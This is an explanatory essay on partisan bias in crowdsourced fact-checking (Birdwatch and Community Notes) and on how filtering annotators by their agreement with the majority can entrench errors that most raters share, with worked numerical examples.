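Twitter started Birdwatch in January 2021 as a pilot for fact-checking by its users. Participants could flag any tweet as misleading, write a note explaining why, and rate other people's notes as helpful or unhelpful. Twitter later renamed the program Community Notes and adopted an algorithm that identifies agreement between raters who usually disagree.

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied Twitter's Birdwatch pilot in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). According to Hendrix's *Researchers Explore Partisanship in Twitter Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Program Birdwatch* (2022), they combined Twitter's records of notes and ratings with the tweets themselves, and estimated users' politics with methods from earlier research. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, a later working paper on the same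 pilot, Martel, Allen and colleagues inferred users' politics from the accounts they followed. This method assumes that people mostly follow politicians they agree with, and it cannot estimate the politics of anyone who follows no political accounts.

The users' politics predicted their judgements better than the content of the tweets and notes did. Hendrix reports that the pattern seemed to hold even for non-political tweets. The first two rows of the table, taken from MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), show the share of notes that each party's supporters rated helpful. The other rows combine those figures in different proportions.

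| Raters | Notes by Democrats | Notes by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republicans | 25.9% | 87.1% |
| 80% Democrats, 20% Republicans | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| Half and half | 54.5% | 65.2% |
| 20% Democrats, 80% Republicans | 37.3% | 78.3% |

Democrats' notes seem much better than Republicans' notes when 80% of the raters are Democrats, and much worse when 80% are Republicans. With an even split, Republicans' notes seem somewhat better, because Republicans rated their own side's notes 61 percentage points higher than the other side's, while the gap for Democrats was 40 points. Republicans may have been more partisan, or their notes may have been better, and we can't tell which from these percentages.

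### What people check and what they conclude

Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a fellow Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a fellow Republican's. If both groups had seen the same tweets and chosen only the misleading ones, both would have been more likely to fact-check the same party's tweets. One party's users may still have posted more misleading tweets, which would affect both figures.

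That could reflect bias in which tweets people choose to check, in how they judge them, or in both. Users who check only opponents' tweets but judge each one fairly leave gaps in the data, while users who call an opponent's claim misleading but would accept the same claim from an ally add wrong labels.

Missing flags can also mislead, even when every flag is correct. Suppose users never flag accurate tweets, and each user who sees a false tweet has a 30% chance of flagging it if it comes from the other party and a 10% chance if it comes from their own. If eight Democrats and two Republicans see each tweet, a false tweet by a Republican goes unflagged about 5% of the time, and one by a Democrat about 21% of the time. Anyone who treats unflagged tweets as accurate will therefore mistake false tweets by Democrats for accurate ones roughly four times as often as false tweets by Republicans.

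Allen, Martel and Rand had professional fact-checkers review 57 tweets flagged by Birdwatch users to see whether the users were right. For 86% of the tweets, at least one fact-checker rated the tweet misleading, so partisans were often right about the tweets they flagged. However, requiring only one fact-checker to object was a lenient standard, and with only 57 tweets the true rate could be from about 75% to 93%. The review did not cover false tweets that nobody had flagged.

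Martel and colleagues had two fact-checkers review a larger sample of 461 flagged tweets, and 79.4% of users' flags matched the fact-checkers' judgements. The team also had Mechanical Turk workers judge which party each tweet favoured. The table covers flags by users whose politics the team could estimate.

| Flagged tweet | Misleading, according to fact-checkers | Not misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the other side | 67.1% of flags | 16.2% |
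| Favoured the user's own side | 11.8% | 4.8% |

About 83% of the flags were on tweets that favoured the other side, and about 81% of those flags were right, compared with 71% of flags on tweets that favoured the user's own side. If users had flagged the other side on weaker evidence, one would expect the reverse. The comparison is indirect, because nobody knows how many accurate tweets from each side users had read and not flagged. The sample also included every tweet with three or more notes, and those may have been the more obvious cases.

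A survey in the same working paper came closer to separating the two biases, because all 2,380 American participants saw the same 80 headlines. They could flag any they thought false or misleading. The odds of flagging a headline were about a quarter higher if it favoured the other party, whether it was true or false. The odds were nearly five times as high for a false political headline as for a true one.

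Party loyalty therefore affected flagging, but much less than accuracy did. The false headlines came from Snopes, a fact-checking website, and the true ones from mainstream news outlets, so many were probably easier to judge than a typical disputed tweet. Participants also had to write an explanation for each flag, so some may have recognised a falsehood from their own side but not bothered to report it.

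Removing the most committed partisans would not have helped. The more politically motivated half of the participants supplied two thirds of the flags, and 77% of their flags were on false headlines, compared with 61.5% for the other half.

### Balanced crowds and professional fact-checkers

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) did not let raters choose what to check. They recruited 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk and gave each person 20 articles drawn at random from a set of 207. Facebook had supplied the articles through an automated process that favoured civic and health topics, suspected falsehoods and widely shared posts.

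Half the raters saw only each article's headline and opening sentence, and the other half also saw the publisher's web domain. Both groups scored each article on seven scales, including accuracy and trustworthiness, and the team averaged the scores. Three professional fact-checkers read the full articles, researched them and scored them on the same scales.

For each article, the team then drew equal numbers of raters who preferred the Democrats and raters who preferred the Republicans, and averaged their ratings. It repeated the draw 1,000 times for each crowd size.

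| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One fact-checker with another | 0.62 |
| Crowd of 8 that saw the publisher, with the fact-checkers' average | 0.58 |
| Crowd of 12 that did not see the publisher, with the fact-checkers' average | 0.57 |
| Crowd of 22 that saw the publisher, with the fact-checkers' average | 0.66 |

The two smaller crowds did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' benchmark of 0.62, and the crowd of 22 was significantly above it. The benchmark is slightly too easy, because the crowds were compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which contains less individual noise than one fact-checker's rating. If the three varied equally in their ratings, the larger crowd's correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker. A crowd of 22 would then be nearly as close to a fact-checker as a second fact-checker is, which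 is still impressive given that its members spent an average of 36 seconds on each article.

The professional fact-checkers' ratings correlated less with one another on political articles (0.56) than on non-political ones (0.69), while the crowds matched the fact-checkers' average about equally well on both.

The team also formed single-party crowds of 26, and Democrats matched the fact-checkers significantly better than Republicans did. Republicans also agreed less with the fact-checkers about non-political articles, which weakens the reading, open to some critics, that the gap is evidence of liberal bias among fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues advise caution because their sample was not nationally representative.

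The experiment shows that balanced crowds can work, but it is weak evidence that they work because opposite biases cancel, since the Democratic crowds did not do significantly better or worse than the balanced ones. Much of the improvement could come from averaging out random errors, which also happens in a one-party crowd.

### An 80 to 20 pool

The arithmetic shows when opposite biases would cancel. Let T be the rating an article deserves, c an error that both camps share, and b the size of the partisan error, which is upwards for the camp that the article favours and downwards for the other. If the favoured camp makes up a share p of the raters, then with enough raters

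average rating = T + c + b(2p − 1)

With equal camps, p is 0.5 and the last term disappears.

Suppose two articles, one favouring party A and the other party B, both deserve a 4 on a seven-point scale. Supporters of each party rate the article they like at 5.5 and the other at 2.5, and the two groups share no error. In an evenly split pool, both articles average 4. In a pool with 80% A supporters, the article favouring A averages 4.9 (0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 2.5) and the article favouring B averages 3.1. Recruiting more people from the same pool would not close this 1.8-point gap.

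A dataset builder who knows each rater's party can fix this by averaging each party's raters separately and then averaging the two results, which gives 4 again. This makes the score noisier, because in a panel of ten with two B supporters, those two would carry half the weight.

Equal numbers of supporters from each side don't cancel out bias if one side's error is larger. If A supporters rate an article 1.5 points too high and B supporters rate it 0.5 points too low, an even split gives an average that is 0.5 points too high. A mix of one A supporter to three B supporters would give the correct rating, but nobody could work out that ratio without already knowing the correct rating.

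Allen and colleagues expect partisan bias to be roughly symmetrical, and point out that the two American parties have about equal support. They warn that in other settings a majority could certify falsehoods about an ethnic minority. They are also unsure whether their results apply to systems like Birdwatch, where users choose what to rate and could coordinate an attack.

Balancing the two camps also does not reduce c. *A Modest Ox*, in Tech Policy Press, points out that people design false stories to trick readers, which is not a problem when a crowd guesses an ox's weight. A story that fools both camps will get too high a rating from any mixture of them.

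### Which biases held up on new data

In the doctoral thesis *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) looked for biases in crowd ratings of statements by American and Australian politicians. Professional fact-checkers had already rated the statements, so each rater's error was measurable. In the first stage, an exploratory analysis of existing ratings, Republicans and people who called themselves very conservative overestimated how true statements were more than others did. Raters also seemed to overestimate most when a statement matched their own politics.

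Patterns found this way can be accidents of one dataset, so the second stage tested them on new data with preregistered hypotheses. In this stage, 302 American raters judged a set of 180 statements.

| Hypothesis from the first data | Result on the new data |
|---|---|
| Raters overestimate truthfulness in general | Supported |
| Raters overestimate speakers they like and underestimate those they dislike | Supported |
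| More confident raters make larger errors | Supported |
| Raters' errors depend on whether a statement matches their politics | No clear evidence (p = 0.112) |
| Raters who trust politics more are less accurate | Not supported |
| Raters who reason more analytically are more accurate | Not supported |
| Raters who believe more strongly in science are more accurate | The reverse: they made larger errors |

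The main partisan pattern therefore did not hold up, and raters' own party had no clear effect on their errors either. These results are not strong evidence that partisanship was absent, because the test covered two Australian parties as well as the two American ones. Americans have little reason to take sides between Labor and the Liberals, so including those parties could have diluted an effect that existed only for American politicians.

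Partisanship could also affect ratings through how much raters like a speaker, since people tend to like politicians from their own party. Raters' liking for a speaker correlated with overestimation at 0.25. The causation could be reversed, because believing a statement may make raters like the speaker more.

The general overestimation averaged 0.33 on a scale where false is −1 and true is 1. It corresponds to c in the formula, so a politically balanced pool would not have removed it. Errors can also depend on the speaker's party even when the raters belong to neither party. These American raters overestimated the truthfulness of statements from Australia's Labor Party by an average of 0.51 and of statements from its Liberal Party by 0.08.

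An earlier experiment in the thesis raises a further problem for balanced crowds, which is how to assign raters to camps. Raters' party identification made no significant difference to how well they told true statements from false ones, but their opinion of a wall on the US border with Mexico did. Opponents of the wall did better than supporters. A pool that is balanced on one of these measures can also be unbalanced on the other. Of the 302 raters in the later study, 53% considered themselves Democrats and 27% Republicans, but 53% supported the wall and 25% opposed it.

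## Community Notes: requiring agreement across opposed raters

Balancing a pool of raters by politics requires someone to sort them into camps first. Community Notes (formerly Birdwatch) instead infers the camps from volunteers' ratings of one another's notes. X (formerly Twitter) displays a note publicly "if enough contributors from different points of view rate that note as helpful". This method, called bridging-based aggregation, scores an item by the approval it gets from raters who usually disagree, rather than by its total approval.

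Peng and Grimmelmann describe a typical case in *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024). A post shared an article about rising cancer rates among younger people and asked sarcastically what had changed in the last few years, hinting at Covid vaccines. The note's writer pointed out that the study behind the article covered only years up to 2019, before the vaccines existed.

Volunteers need at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026).

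### How the model scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, adapted a method that recommendation systems use to predict which films a customer will like. Their model counts a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, and predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

The overall mean, μ, reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept, i_u, is higher for lenient raters. The note intercept, i_n, is the note's appeal after accounting for the other terms. The rater factor, f_u, and the note factor, f_n, are positions on a single line of viewpoints. Their product raises the prediction when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

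The model uses only the ratings, with no labels for who is on the left or the right. It finds the values that best reproduce those ratings, so raters who judge the same notes alike end up near each other on the line.

Suppose μ and the rater intercepts are zero, 80% of the raters belong to a camp with a rater factor of +1, and the rest belong to a camp with a rater factor of −1. Everyone in the larger camp likes the first note, and nobody in the smaller camp does. In each camp, 80% of raters like the second note.

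| Note | Larger camp | Smaller camp | Average rating | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 100% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Broadly liked | 80% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

A simple average gives both notes the same score. Fitting the partisan note's ratings requires i_n + f_n = 1 and i_n − f_n = 0, so the intercept i_n and the factor f_n are both 0.5. For the broadly liked note, both expressions must equal 0.8, so the intercept is 0.8 and the factor is zero. The intercept is halfway between the two camps' approval rates, whatever each camp's share of the pool. This matches the earlier correction that averaged each party separately, but it does not require knowing the raters' parties.

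Real notes rarely get such complete ratings, and sometimes only one camp rates a note. If ten raters from the +1 camp all like a note, any intercept and factor that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, so the note might be good or might just suit that camp. Wojcik and colleagues resolve this by adding penalties of 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor to the squared prediction errors that the model minimises. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as large, the model tends to attribute approval to viewpoint. The note in this example gets an intercept of only about 0.17 and a factor of about 0.83. If ten raters from the other camp also like it, its intercept rises to about 0.99.

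The display rule uses the note intercept because it is the part of a note's approval that viewpoint and leniency do not explain. In the 2022 version, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to count as "helpful" and appear under the post. At −0.08 or below it counted as "not helpful", and anything in between needed more ratings. (These thresholds do not apply directly to the worked example, which leaves out the overall mean.)

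The model runs twice. After the first run, it drops raters whose early ratings matched the notes' provisional statuses less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar one for note writers removed about half the raters in 2022. The Community Notes documentation page *Contributor Scores* gives the same cut-off.

X has since added models for particular topics, language groups and newer regions. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) report in *Two Fault Lines* that the current system also limits how partisan a displayed note can be, by requiring a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and sets a minimum for how far helpful ratings must outnumber unhelpful ones. A note's status usually locks after two weeks.

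### Tests against a simpler rule

Birdwatch had previously displayed notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful. Under that rule, if 85% of raters belonged to one camp, a note that only they found helpful would be displayed.

Wojcik and colleagues, all Twitter employees, compared the rules by surveying Twitter users outside the programme. They randomly assigned people to see a tweet alone or with its note, and asked whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A separate group rated how helpful the notes were.

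In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by the old rule were 22% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 41% for notes chosen by the new type of model. Both parties also found the new notes more helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. The larger gain among Republicans would make sense if the old rule had favoured notes that suited a mostly Democratic pool of raters, but the survey did not test that explanation.

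The 41% is probably too high. The whole survey used only 38 notes, and the team used its results to choose among several candidate algorithms, which tends to favour one that did well by chance. A second survey in April 2022, with 46 notes, tested the chosen algorithm and found a reduction of 26%. This effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, although nearly 80% of Democrats and only about half of Republicans called the notes helpful.

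People who had seen a note on a tweet were less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, but not detectably less likely to call the tweet accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept that a specific claim is wrong and still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

In a separate experiment on the live site, Twitter randomly showed or hid notes on posts. Users who saw the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet those posts. The team misclassified some users because of delays in the data, so the true effect may be larger.

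None of these tests checked whether the notes were true. The survey counted a note as informative if it made people less likely to agree with a potentially misleading tweet. A persuasive false note attached to a true tweet would also have passed.

### Whether displayed notes are accurate

Later evidence on accuracy is encouraging but limited. In *Community Notes* (2025), Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo cite 2024 research in which notes rated helpful also tended to be accurate, at least in some subject areas. Peng and Grimmelmann conclude that early evidence suggests the corrections are accurate.

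Notes that link to professional fact-checkers are rated helpful somewhat more often. Stewart and colleagues examined 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025 and found that 12.7% of those citing a certified fact-checking organisation reached "helpful" status, compared with 8.1% of the others. Raters may value the source, or fact-checkers may tend to write about clearer falsehoods. Only 3.2% of notes cited such an organisation.

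This small share may still matter as platforms move away from paying professional fact-checkers. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, describes a similar programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads that relies on users instead of outside fact-checking organisations. Meta had been a major source of income for these organisations. After it announced that it would end the partnership in the US, 30% of the organisations surveyed expected to publish less, which would leave volunteers with fewer fact-checks to cite.

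### A second line of division

The model has one factor per rater, so it can represent only one kind of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues chose one factor to avoid fitting noise in a small dataset. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one factor is still enough by refitting the basic model to 212.9 million ratings from about 1.07 million raters, which X had published by June 2026.

They also compared models with different numbers of factors on a smaller release from July. On ratings not used to fit the models, the typical prediction error was 0.377 with no factor, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. A third factor barely reduced it (0.289). In another test, they estimated raters' positions without using notes about Covid or Ukraine, and the second factor still improved predictions of how those raters judged notes on these topics. The second factor therefore seems to reflect something lasting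 about raters, not just the subject of a note.

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first line as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The second label is a guess based on which topics lie furthest from the centre, because nobody asked the raters whom they trust.

If the model leaves out a division among raters, a lopsided pool can still skew its results. Suppose everyone who trusts institutions likes a note and nobody else does. If 80% of each political camp trusts institutions, then 80% of each camp will like the note, and a model with only a political factor will give it an intercept of 0.8, as if it were broadly liked. If only 30% of each camp trusts institutions, the same note gets 0.3. Adding a second factor for trust would make the intercept 0.5 in both cases.

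Most notes that divide raters along the second line stay unpublished. Andreou and Sirivianos studied notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of the fifth that divided raters least along the second line, but only 11.7% of the fifth that divided them most.

Adding a second factor would not by itself get these notes published, because their intercepts were low in both versions of the model. Some may have scored low because they are less helpful. X would also have to decide whether to require agreement across both factors, which would be stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which would be looser.

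Two observations by Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, support keeping one factor. A single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and most raters score less than 1% of notes, which leaves little data for estimating more factors. Andreou and Sirivianos reply to the comparison with legislatures that strict party voting can hide other disagreements. In their tests, a second factor improved predictions of unseen ratings, but not when they shuffled the ratings at random, which makes the improvement hard to explain as noise.

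### Careless and organised raters

Once the model has allowed for viewpoint and leniency, it gives every rater equal influence. Goyal and colleagues describe the remaining part of a rating as

d = rating − μ − i_u − (f_u × f_n)

The note's intercept is roughly the average of d across its raters, shrunk towards zero by the penalty. A rater who reads the sources counts as much as one who clicks at random, so a note needs many ratings before its score is stable.

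Giving more weight to predictable raters would be a poor solution, because committed partisans are the easiest to predict. Goyal and colleagues instead add a sensitivity, ρ_u, that measures how strongly a rater's judgements follow note quality after allowing for viewpoint:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + (ρ_u × i_n) + (f_u × f_n)

The standard model sets every rater's sensitivity, ρ_u, to 1. If half the raters had a sensitivity of 0.5 and half 1.5, equal weighting would need 25% more ratings to reach the same precision.

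In a test on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the revised model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard one to estimate the quality of heavily rated notes equally well. Its estimates also changed less when the researchers added simulated groups of coordinated raters.

The true quality of a note is unknown, so Goyal and colleagues define a good estimate as one that quickly approaches the value it would reach with unlimited ratings. If most raters share a mistake, a model's estimate can meet this definition while approaching the wrong value.

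Raters may also organise to change a note's status. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that lost its "helpful" status about a day after the person it corrected asked a large online following to rate it unhelpful. The campaign may not have caused the change, since ordinary ratings can also move a note's score. Requiring agreement across camps makes it harder for one side to control the outcome, but raters within a camp may still not rate independently or honestly.

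### Notes that never appear

Most notes stay hidden because they never gather enough agreement. Among the English notes that Stewart and colleagues examined, 7.8% were "helpful", 4.1% were "not helpful" and 88.1% still needed more ratings. They also cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation had not been published.

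Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams, but only 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. Almost everyone dislikes fraud, whatever their politics. Writers also tend to take sides, with 71% of notes falling in the writer's own political camp. The system is therefore least likely to publish corrections on topics where partisan errors are most common. A post without a note may be accurate, unchecked or too divisive for raters to agree about.

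Coverage of languages is uneven too. More than 90% of the notes in the study by Stewart and colleagues were in English, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese or French. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each, 42 had no note rated helpful. Among languages with more notes, the share rated helpful ranged from 5.8% in Polish to 24.3% in Serbian, so something besides the number of notes also affects that share.

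A shortage of raters explains much of the gap in publication rates for some languages. X published 7.8% of Greek notes and 10.9% of all notes, but a typical Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, while the Hindi rate remained below average at 9.3%. The adjustment is imperfect because publication can attract more ratings.

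### A false belief that both camps hold

Peng and Grimmelmann argue that requiring agreement across opposed groups selects notes that are both corrective and persuasive. Suppose one group tends to believe a false claim and another tends to doubt it. A note that only the believers like probably supports the claim, while one that only the doubters like will not change the believers' minds. A note that both groups like is more likely to correct the claim in a way that believers accept.

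The argument works only if some group doubts the claim. Suppose instead that 80% of each camp believes that lightning never strikes the same place twice. One post repeats this belief, and somebody adds an accurate note correcting it. Another post truthfully reports that lightning struck the same tower twice, and somebody adds a false note saying this is impossible. If raters judge by what they already believe, 20% of each camp will like the accurate note and 80% will like the false one. The last row of the table shows what happens if the false note also includes a political joke that pleases the larger camp and annoys the smaller one.

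| Note | Larger camp | Smaller camp | Average rating | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| False | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0 |
| False, with the joke | 100% | 60% | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The model removes the effect of the joke, which had raised the average to 0.92, but not the effect of the false belief. The false note therefore gets the same intercept as the broadly liked note in the earlier example. Adding raters or using an evenly split pool would not change this.

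The earlier formula for a partisan pool shows why. The two camps' average ratings are T + c + b and T + c − b, where T is the deserved rating, c is the error both camps share, and b is the partisan error. The note factor captures b and the intercept is T + c, but no set of ratings can show how much of that sum is shared error.

Real raters judge by more than their existing beliefs. Notes usually come with a source, and the Twitter surveys showed that reading a note can change people's minds about a claim. An accurate note on lightning with a link to a weather service might persuade most raters in both camps. A shared error is more likely to survive when the evidence is hard to find or understand, or when both camps trust the same mistaken source. A false note with a convincing link can also change people's minds.

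Giving reliable raters extra weight could make a shared error harder to correct. Raters who reject the false note disagree with its provisional "helpful" status, so the 66% filter counts that rating against them. If such notes were common, the filter could remove the raters who judged them correctly. The revised model by Goyal and colleagues would have a similar problem, because it measures a rater's sensitivity against quality estimates that already contain the shared error.

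## Quality control that scores raters by their agreement with others

Many dataset builders filter paid raters much as Community Notes filters its volunteers. They treat the majority label as correct and score each rater by how often that rater's labels match it.

Some crowdsourcing projects discard the work of raters who agree with others too rarely, and some pay a bonus for each match. Others turn items that earlier raters agreed on into test questions and exclude newcomers who fail them. These practices can catch careless raters, but they also penalise anyone who avoids an error that most raters share.

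### How common filters and majority votes are

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. Among papers that used crowds, 72% of those on social topics such as hate speech reported filtering or validating the labels after collection, compared with 62.5% of the others. Majority vote was the most common way to settle disagreements in rating tasks on social topics (50%), while 25% kept the full spread of answers.

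The figures for filtering also count attention checks and repeated questions, so fewer papers than they suggest will have filtered raters by agreement. The figures are also imprecise. When pairs of people coded a smaller set of papers by hand, their chance-corrected agreement on whether a task had any filtering was only 0.19.

An earlier survey, *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* by Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), defines the quality of a crowdsourced task as how far the output meets or exceeds the requester's expectations. By that definition, a requester who shares the raters' misconception would count their wrong labels as good work.

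### What a low cut-off catches

Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, had Mechanical Turk workers label posts and comments from a Reddit forum as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither, with eight workers labelling each one. The team accepted only workers with a 98% approval rate and at least 1,000 completed tasks. Even so, 74.6% and 71.0% of the labels in the first two main batches matched the majority, compared with 79.8% in the best trial.

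The team inspected the work and found that a few prolific workers had labelled texts without reading them, either at random or by a fixed pattern. Their approval rates did not reveal this, because requesters are often reluctant to reject work.

The team then calculated how often each worker matched the majority of the other workers on the same items, and flagged anyone below 25%. It had the flagged workers' items relabelled, and agreement in the two batches rose to 87% and 91%. For later batches, it admitted only workers who had matched the majority at least half the time over 20 or more labels.

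A 25% cut-off is very low for a task with three options, since someone choosing at random would match about a third of the time. An honest worker with unusual views is unlikely to fall below it. A worker who always clicks "anti-Brexit" probably would, because only about 18% of the finished dataset has that label. But a worker who always clicks "neither" would match about 78% of the time and pass both cut-offs without reading anything. The rule therefore catches careless workers only if they tend to choose unpopular answers.

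The rise in agreement is weak evidence that the labels improved, because removing the workers who agree least with the others tends to raise agreement whether or not those workers were right. The inspection is better evidence, because it showed that some workers had not read the texts.

### How a filter can remove the most accurate raters

A stricter cut-off can do damage. Suppose ten raters label items with two possible answers. Seven of them share a bias that makes them wrong 90% of the time on a fifth of the items, perhaps because they misread a dialect that the other three know. The seven are right 90% of the time on the remaining items, and the other three are right 90% of the time on all items.

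The majority label is usually wrong on the affected items. For simplicity, this calculation treats it as always wrong there and always right elsewhere. The biased raters then match the majority label 90% of the time on both kinds of item. They are right on 90% of the ordinary items but only 10% of the affected ones, or 74% overall (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The other three raters are right on 90% of all items but match the majority label on only 74%.

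| Raters | Match the majority label | Are right |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with the bias | 90% | 74% |
| Three without it | 74% | 90% |

A requester who drops everyone below 80% will remove all three accurate raters and keep all seven biased ones. On the affected items, the wrong label's average share of the vote rises from 66% to 90%. Agreement between pairs of raters rises from 76% to 82%, so a requester who can see only agreement will conclude that the filter worked, even though the average accuracy of a single label falls from 79% to 74%.

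The filter has less effect on the final labels, since most were already wrong on the affected items. With all ten raters, the wrong label wins outright on 88% of these items and ties on another 10%. With the seven who remain after filtering, it wins on 99.7%. The filter does more harm by removing the disagreement among raters. Before filtering, raters split about 66 to 34 on affected items and 90 to 10 on ordinary ones, so someone looking through the votes could have noticed that some items were unusually divisive. After filtering, the votes on both kinds of item split 90 to 10.

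The risk depends on the cut-off and on the share of items, a, that the majority labels wrongly. The accurate raters match the majority label at a rate of 0.9 − 0.8a.

| Cut-off | Share of affected items above which the accurate raters fail |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 66% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 81% |

The 25% rule in the Brexit study is therefore unlikely to remove accurate raters, even where a shared bias is common. But the figures in the table are averages over many items. An accurate rater who has labelled only a few items, or who got a batch full of misleading ones, could still fail a cut-off that looks safe on average.

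### Test questions with the wrong answers

Test questions can carry the same error over to raters who have not started work. Suppose a requester makes test questions from items on which at least 80% of raters agreed. With all ten raters in the pool, few of the affected items qualify, because the three accurate raters usually vote against the wrong label. Only about 4% of the test questions will have a wrong answer marked as correct. A new rater without the bias will score 87% on average.

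If the requester has dropped the three, affected items will become test questions as often as ordinary ones do, and a fifth of the test questions will have the wrong answer. A newcomer without the bias will score 74% on average, while one with the bias will score 90%. With a pass mark of 80%, the requester will mostly recruit people who share the bias. Each step depends on the one before and looks like careful quality control.

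Requiring strong agreement on test questions is therefore a reasonable safeguard as long as the pool contains enough people who would disagree. It does not protect against an error that almost everyone makes, such as approving pictures of domestic ferrets as black-footed ferrets.

### Paying people to match

Unlike a filter, which changes who does the work, a reward for matching can change how people answer. If the ten raters in the example earned 10 cents for each match, the biased ones would average 9 cents per item and the accurate ones 7.4 cents. An accurate rater who noticed which answers were popular could earn about a fifth more by giving the wrong label on the affected items.

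In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced the ESP Game, an early system that rewarded matches, with points instead of money. It paired strangers online and showed both the same image. The players could not communicate, and each typed words until they had both entered the same one, which became a label for the image. Words that earlier pairs had agreed on could become off-limits to later players.

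In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) built a program that played the game without looking at the image. It guessed what its partner would type, using the off-limits words and a model of which labels tend to occur together. If "sky" was off-limits, "blue" would be a sensible guess. The program matched its human partner on 69% of all images, and on 81% of those with at least one off-limits word.

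The labels that the program and its human partner agreed on were not necessarily wrong, because the human had seen the image. But a match was poor evidence that both players had looked at the image, and a label that a program can predict from earlier labels adds little information. The reward had encouraged players to type obvious words, so Robertson and colleagues proposed giving more points for less predictable ones.

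Economists have designed more sophisticated rewards, known as peer-prediction mechanisms, which pay people according to how their answers relate to those of others. Under the right conditions, working carefully and answering honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else does so, nobody gains by doing otherwise. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) showed that these mechanisms also have equilibria in which nobody does the work. These equilibria arise whenever people can coordinate on a signal that they all see and that takes little effort to observe.

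To see how this happens, suppose students grade one another's essays as good or bad and earn $1 for each match with another grader. Reading an essay carefully takes effort that a student values at 10 cents and gives the right grade 90% of the time. Judging by length takes no effort and gives the right grade 70% of the time.

| What the student does | If the others read carefully | If the others judge by length |
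|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | $0.72 | $0.56 |
| Judges by length | $0.66 | $1.00 |

A student does best to read carefully if everyone else does, but loses 44 cents per essay by reading carefully when everyone else judges by length. Both situations are stable, and judging by length leaves the graders better off because it takes no effort and they always match. They can do this without conspiring because they can all see how long an essay is. Raters who judge chatbot answers could coordinate on length or a confident tone in the same way.

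Gao and colleagues propose checking some answers against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. They compared keeping the peer-based reward for unchecked answers with paying a fixed amount for them. Paying a fixed amount gave stronger incentives with fewer checks than a large class of peer-prediction mechanisms, so rewarding agreement weakened incentives even when some correct answers were available.

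In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pressure in ordinary labelling work. After reviewing 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025, they argue that workers in insecure jobs often give the answers they think the requester wants, because honest disagreement could cost them money. They also criticise statistical models that treat raters as noisy sensors and count differences in outlook as errors. They prefer datasets that record the range of people's views instead of a single right answer.

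Their review is a thematic reading of the literature and does not measure how often workers hide their views. Its recommendation also suits some tasks better than others. The Brexit workers who labelled without reading had no view to record. When an item has a correct answer, as in the example with ten raters, keeping every vote preserves the accurate minority's answers but still shows 66% support for the wrong label.

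### Why repeated checks can make a wrong label look certain

A requester who doubts a label can ask someone else to check it. *JABER* shows that such checks can be worse than not checking if the checkers share a bias and the requester treats their answers as independent.

Suppose the requester believes that checkers approve 90% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the label is right by nine, and each rejection divides them by nine. If the odds start even, two approvals raise the probability that the label is right to 98.8%.

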